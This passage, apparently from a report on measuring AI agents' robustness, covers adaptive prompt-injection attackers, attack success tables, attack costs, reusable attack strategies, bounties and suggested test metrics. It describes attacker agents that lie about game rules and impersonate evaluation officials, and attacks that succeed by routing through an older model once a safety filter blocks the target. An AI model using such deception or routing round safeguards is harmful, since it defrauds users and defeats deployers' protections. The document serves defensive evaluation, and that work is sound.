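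Wang and colleagues then showed each model its worst games, had it write a short list of lessons, and added the list to its instructions. Against the same opponent in ultimatum bargaining, GPT-5.2's average rose from −13.10 to 9.30, and GPT-OSS-120B's from −25 to 7. The intervals for these improvements are centred correctly. All six models ended above zero, but none reached 10 points, half of what an equal split would give them.

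In that test, the opponent couldn't respond to the new rules. Wang and colleagues say that most of the improved models also held up in preliminary tests against an opponent that had searched again. They say a minority needed more rounds of training. A company would also need to check that warier agents still make good deals with honest customers.

The games are much simpler than a real theft because the opponent can practise on its target without alerting anyone, it keeps every point, and nobody reverses the deal. Wang and colleagues also don't subtract the cost of the search. If each point were worth a dollar and the search cost $1,000, the opponent would need about 53 games against GPT-5.2 to break even.

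### Stronger attackers change the ranking

A model that resists fixed attacks better than another can be more vulnerable when the attacker adapts. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen and colleagues found that unchanged injections worked on 0.6% of tasks with Kimi K2 and 2.1% with Claude Sonnet 5. When the attacker could revise the injections, they worked about three times as often on Kimi as on Sonnet.

Test results also depend on the choice of adaptive attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares two versions of an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Each version made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding tasks. The last two columns show results with an added filter that looks for injections before the model acts on them.

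| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with filter | Tasks broken despite the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker and much worse against the stronger one. The filter stopped most individual attempts, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded on nearly every task. The filter would be very useful to a defender who expects each agent to receive one malicious email, but stopping a persistent attacker requires other defenses too.

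Both attackers trained on the same 40 tasks they were tested on, so their success rates are higher than a criminal could expect. Unexpectedly, every successful attack by the stronger attacker came through an older model, which answers requests when a safety filter stops Fable 5.1 from doing so.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, varied both the attacker's skill and its budget. Their attacker is a group of 16 agents that share notes and can make up to 320 attempts on each of 100 tasks. It tries to make the target take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. Three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded on 13 tasks within 150 attempts and 34 within 320. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and they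 turned off the defences Google normally adds around the model.

Defences outside the model have done better in some tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attempts to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but ordinary software that checked the model's answers let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is probably easier to write for a known secret than for a false bill.

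*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attacks on a defence that restricts an agent's tools succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards. A good adaptive attack shouldn't do worse than a fixed one, so the 2.6% rate may reflect a weak attacker, as the paper acknowledges.

### The price of finding and reusing an attack

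Some tests now measure what a working attack costs. *SecPO* (2026) reports that training a model to resist injections cut their success rate about tenfold, and that the average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90.

These averages leave out money spent on searches that failed. Suppose that half of all searches succeeded before the training and one in 20 afterwards, and that failures cost as much as successes. The full cost of each working attack would then have risen from about $12 to about $700. Even $700 may not deter a thief who can use the attack many times.

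Automated attackers can also reuse what they learn. Against the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon succeeded on 65 of 100 tasks when it started each one with no stored strategies, and on 95 when it saved strategies that worked and used them on later tasks.

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) designed an automated search for reusable explanations of why an agent might be vulnerable. The system proposes an explanation, tests it with an attack, and keeps it only if repeated tests support it. They ran the system on Claude Code and Codex with three models, then allowed one attempt on each new task.

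| Source of the attack | Average attempts during the search | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues' system | 68 | 47.0% |
| Best competing search method | 97 | 32.8% |
| Attacks published with the tests | None | 37.0% |

Without any search, the published attacks beat the best competing method. But they were written for those tasks, so a criminal couldn't expect free attacks to work as well against a new victim.

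An attack's success during a search can be a poor guide to its success on new tasks. When Mao and colleagues removed the part of their system that reviews its explanations, success during the search fell by less than two percentage points, but success on new tasks fell by almost 18. The explanations also helped with defence, as fixing the conditions they identified lowered the attack success rate on one set of tests by 41 points.

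Competitions give another estimate of what a successful attack costs. In the one Dziemian and colleagues describe, prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt, or about $29 per successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 and less than $2 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In a later one-week bounty, Anthropic and Gray Swan hid which model each participant was attacking. Attack success rates ranged from 0.19% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 to 14.29% for the weakest model. Participants could submit only one successful attack per task and model, which encouraged variety but gave them little reason to find out how often an attack could be reused.

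A standing bounty can measure the cost of an attack more directly. If a company offers $10,000 for a way to make its agent pay a false bill and many skilled people try without success, finding one probably costs more than $10,000. If someone claims the bounty on the first day, the company set it too high or the agent is too weak.

Human testers may soon find too few weaknesses to tell the best models apart. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. OpenAI developed it partly because its latest models did so well on common tests.

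### What a test should report

A more useful test report would give the number of searches, the spending limit for each, the number that succeeded, the average spent on a successful search, and the overall cost per working injection. Suppose testers run ten searches for prompt injections that make an agent pay a false bill, with a limit of $100 each. Four succeed after spending an average of $40, and the other six use up their budgets. The testers have spent $760 on four working injections, or $190 each.

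| Figure | How to measure it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's budget | Limits on money, attempts and labour, plus the attacking model | $100 per search |
| Cost to first success | Spending on all searches, divided by the number that succeed | $190 |
| Cost of reuse | Cost per success on agents not used in the search | $0.25 |
| Value taken | The victim's loss and the amount the attacker could keep | $200 lost, $60 kept |
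| Time until a fix | From first use until the company blocks the attack everywhere | 3 days |

If the injection reaches 100 agents a day and works on 20% of them, the thief robs 60 owners in three days and keeps $3,600. After paying for the search and the emails, the thief has about $3,400 left to cover accomplices and bank accounts. If the company blocks the injection within three hours, the success rate is still 20%, but the thief can expect to keep only $150, which is less than the search cost.

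Laboratory tests can't measure how long a fix takes. The company could measure this with a drill in which testers use a harmless injection on the live service without warning the staff who respond to attacks.

When no search succeeds, the budget is the most important figure. A defender learns much more from "no success after spending $5,000" than from a success rate of 0%. The report should also name the version of the agent and the defences in use, because results go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the successor to Fable 5.1 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, ten weeks after Anthropic published the results above.

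### Dividing the testing budget

A company can start by spending more of its testing budget on the agent abilities where it expects to lose the most. The earlier ranking helps estimate how likely criminals are to attack each ability, but the company also needs to know how much an attack would cost its customers.

Suppose a company has $100,000 for testing. It estimates a 30% chance of an attack on its agents' credentials that would cost $2 million, and a 20% chance of a wave of false payments that would cost $1 million. The expected losses are $600,000 and $200,000. If it sets aside $20,000 for unexpected attacks, it could begin by spending $60,000 on testing credentials and $20,000 on payments.

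It should change this split as results come in. If the first $30,000 of testing on credentials turns up nothing and the first $10,000 on payments turns up three cheap attacks, the next dollar is probably better spent on payments.

The $20,000 reserve should go to testers who choose their own targets, including abilities near the bottom of the ranking. If these testers keep finding attacks that are more profitable than those found in the planned tests, the company should revise the ranking. It should pay for sabotage tests from the separate budget for disasters.

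### How a dollar score can mislead

Tests need to measure how well an agent does its ordinary work as well as how much it loses to attackers, because an agent can avoid all losses by refusing to do anything. In ultimatum bargaining, a version of GPT-5.2 that rejected every offer would have scored zero, 13 points higher than the model's actual score, but it would have been useless as a negotiator.

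A dollar total can also depend on one or two rich targets, as it did in SCONE-bench. A developer could greatly improve the score by fixing the flaw that exposes the most money and leaving 20 smaller ones in place. Reporting the number of flaws and the typical loss alongside the total would reveal this.

Measuring profit also doesn't distinguish theft from hard bargaining. Wang and colleagues' opponent sometimes made ordinary offers, including equal splits, and sometimes lied about the rules. A company may want its agent to handle both, but only the lies would justify closing a customer's account.

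The opponent may also learn tricks that work only in the test. Several of its messages pretended to come from officials running an evaluation and threatened the target with a lower score. An agent that handles a design firm's bills might ignore such a message, or it might obey a similar one that claimed to come from the bank. Testers can check whether the most profitable tactics still work by trying them in a realistic copy of the firm's system.

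Companies that publish a "cost to first success" will have an incentive to make it look high. They can do this by choosing a weak attacker, such as one of the three Gemini models that never succeeded against Argon. Outside testers could prevent this by using the same attacker and budget on every company's agent, and replacing the attacker when a stronger one becomes available.
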